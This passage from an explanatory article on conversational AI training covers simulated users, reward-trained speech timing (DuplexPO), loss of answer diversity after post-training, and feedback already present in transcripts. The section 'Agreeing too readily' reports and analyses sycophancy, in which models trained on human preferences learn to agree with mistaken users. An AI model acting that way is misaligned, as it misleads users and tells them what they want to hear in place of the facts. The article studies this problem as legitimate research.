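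In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the transcript-based simulator beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the role-player-trained one 57.3% of the time, each with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Both assistants had learned to score well with their own simulated partner, but only the second also did better with people. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the role-player's predictable, well-structured messages, which prepare an assistant badly for users who rephrase confusingly or skip steps. In this experiment, reward training helped an assistant more when its simulated partner was a model trained on transcripts without a reward.

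### Learning when to speak

Full-duplex speech models have to decide when to talk as well as what to say. They need to start promptly after the user finishes, stop when interrupted and make brief acknowledgements at sensible moments. Recordings of people talking contain thousands of examples, so imitation seems a natural way to learn this timing.

*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares training by imitation with training by rewards. The baseline was a speech model trained to follow instructions. A second version also learned to imitate natural conversations from the Fisher telephone calls and from Seamless, a collection with more questions and answers. A third version, DuplexPO, used such conversations to score its own timing.

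DuplexPO's training selects short stretches of a recording around important moments, such as a change of speaker. The model reads the real conversation up to that point, then generates several continuations, and a program scores each one. If the model starts speaking τ seconds earlier or later than the person did, the reward for starting is

exp(−τ² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how strict the score is. If σ were half a second, a start half a second late would earn 0.61 and a full second late would earn 0.14. Other parts of the reward cover acknowledgements, stopping after an interruption and avoiding certain unwanted patterns. Continuations that score above the average for that moment become more likely.

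| Measure | Baseline | Imitation of human timing | DuplexPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher: average error in start time | 0.98 s | 1.14 s | 0.69 s |
| Fisher: turns ended in time | 92.1% | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| Seamless: average error in start time | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.03 s |
| Seamless: turns ended in time | 78.5% | 63.0% | 93.6% |
| Hesitant speakers: delay before answering | 7.33 s | 14.24 s | 0.24 s |
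| Hesitant speakers: starts that interrupted the user | 8% | 4% | 5% |

Imitation made most timing measures worse on the same kinds of conversation the model had imitated. The model interrupted hesitant speakers less often, but only because it waited about 14 seconds to answer. DuplexPO answered in a quarter of a second and interrupted almost as rarely. The test with hesitant speakers came from a separate benchmark, so the improvement isn't limited to the two collections that supplied the rewards.

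One likely reason is that the ordinary loss covers everything in a conversation, including casual talk that has little to do with timing, while the reward covers only a few decisions. DuplexPO also trains the model on its own continuations, so the model learns from its own mistakes. The result doesn't rule out teaching timing by imitation, because a loss that gave more weight to the same moments might have worked too.

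DuplexPO kept its other abilities. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.3% on one set of spoken factual questions, and from 72.2% to 73.7% on a science test. A language model preferred its timing to the baseline's in 76.9% of comparisons on Fisher, but that model judged from transcripts, timestamps and summary statistics, not audio. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single right moment to speak, since timing varies between speakers, languages and situations, but their reward uses one person's timing as the target, much as BLEU uses one person's words.

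### Fewer different answers

Feedback can replace one kind of repetitiveness with another. An early chatbot answered every question with "I don't know", while today's assistants give full answers that resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. For 100 open-ended requests, they also converted the answers to vectors and measured how similar each model's answers to the same request were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

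These figures need a comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 similarity even when they expressed clearly different ideas. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In their sample of 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors for time used a river, and the rest were spread over many images. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also say "river" often.

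Neither study compares models before and after feedback. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each request with the same decoding settings and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The "Think" version reasons before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

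| Version | Imitation of written answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, before any reward was used. The written answers for the Think version came from two other language models whose developers had used reinforcement learning, so the Think version may have picked up some effects of feedback from those answers. Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, removed a good deal of variety from the Instruct version. Reinforcement learning alone removed little on average, but its effect depended on the task. On school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, because the reward favoured the most common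 correct method.

Some of this variety was not worth keeping. When a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum, most of them are wrong. On one programming test, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers. The loss is harder to judge in story writing, where both tuned versions lost about 63% of their variety, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The version with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

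Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the favourite answers are already present in base models. They trained an eight-billion-parameter base model on about 1,000 examples of instructions and answers, including 30 metaphors on other topics to teach the format. The model then favoured one image for most of the five topics they tested. When they added a training example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors and didn't pick up the sandwich. The model needed five to seven copies of such an odd example to adopt it, while a single example of an already popular image made that image much more common.

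These findings are compatible. A base model can give its most likely answer only occasionally, as the invented network did with "I don't know" at 2%, and later training can make that answer dominant. The reward formula also tends to do this, because it multiplies the starting probabilities. If two answers earn the same reward, the more common one stays ahead, and even a small difference in reward can turn a slight lead into a large one.

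### Agreeing too readily

A reward based on people's preferences includes their mistakes, such as preferring answers that agree with their own views. A model that learns to give such answers is called sycophantic. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at a significant rate.

A slight bias among raters can become a large one in the model. In an invented example, a model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time, and raters choose the agreeable answer over the correct one 55% of the time. In a standard model of preferences, the difference in reward between the two answers is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, so the model agrees with the mistaken user about 86% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this limit, and the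 calculation assumes that raters show the same bias on every question.

The evidence from real models is less clear. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier work found that some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on human preferences, but most of that evidence is observational and often can't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training method. People also agree with each other to be polite, so a model trained only on transcripts would be somewhat sycophantic too. A reward for relevance can't remove this fault, because a sycophantic reply is closely tied to the message even though it isn't tied to the facts.

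### Feedback already in the transcripts

One objection to this comparison is that transcripts are full of feedback. A helpdesk user writes "yes, now it works!", a listener laughs or changes the subject, and Reddit users vote on each other's comments. On this view, a lack of feedback can't be why transcript-trained models give unanchored replies, because they have already had plenty of it.

The transcripts show whether the specialist's advice worked, but next-reply training doesn't use that information as a score, so the advice counts the same either way. The training text usually doesn't include votes.

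Developers can delete comments with few votes or give them less weight, as Lison and Bibauw did with doubtful subtitle pairs. They can also add the vote count as a label and ask for high-scoring replies, which is the conditional training that See and colleagues used for questions. Both methods still train the model to imitate people, but more selectively. If developers instead train a second network to predict votes and use its predictions to reward the model's own replies, the training does include feedback.

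DuplexPO is the best evidence that it matters how human conversations are used in training. The model's timing improved when natural conversations served as a standard for scoring its own attempts, but mostly did not when it was trained to imitate them.

Reactions and votes are harder to turn into a reward than start times. A vote depends not only on whether a comment was right but also on how many people saw it and whether they found it funny. A network that learns from votes is also trained only on comments people wrote, so it may wrongly score the odd replies a model produces once training begins to favour high scores. Gul and colleagues could retrain their detector on their simulator's new output, but a fixed collection of human conversations contains no such output.
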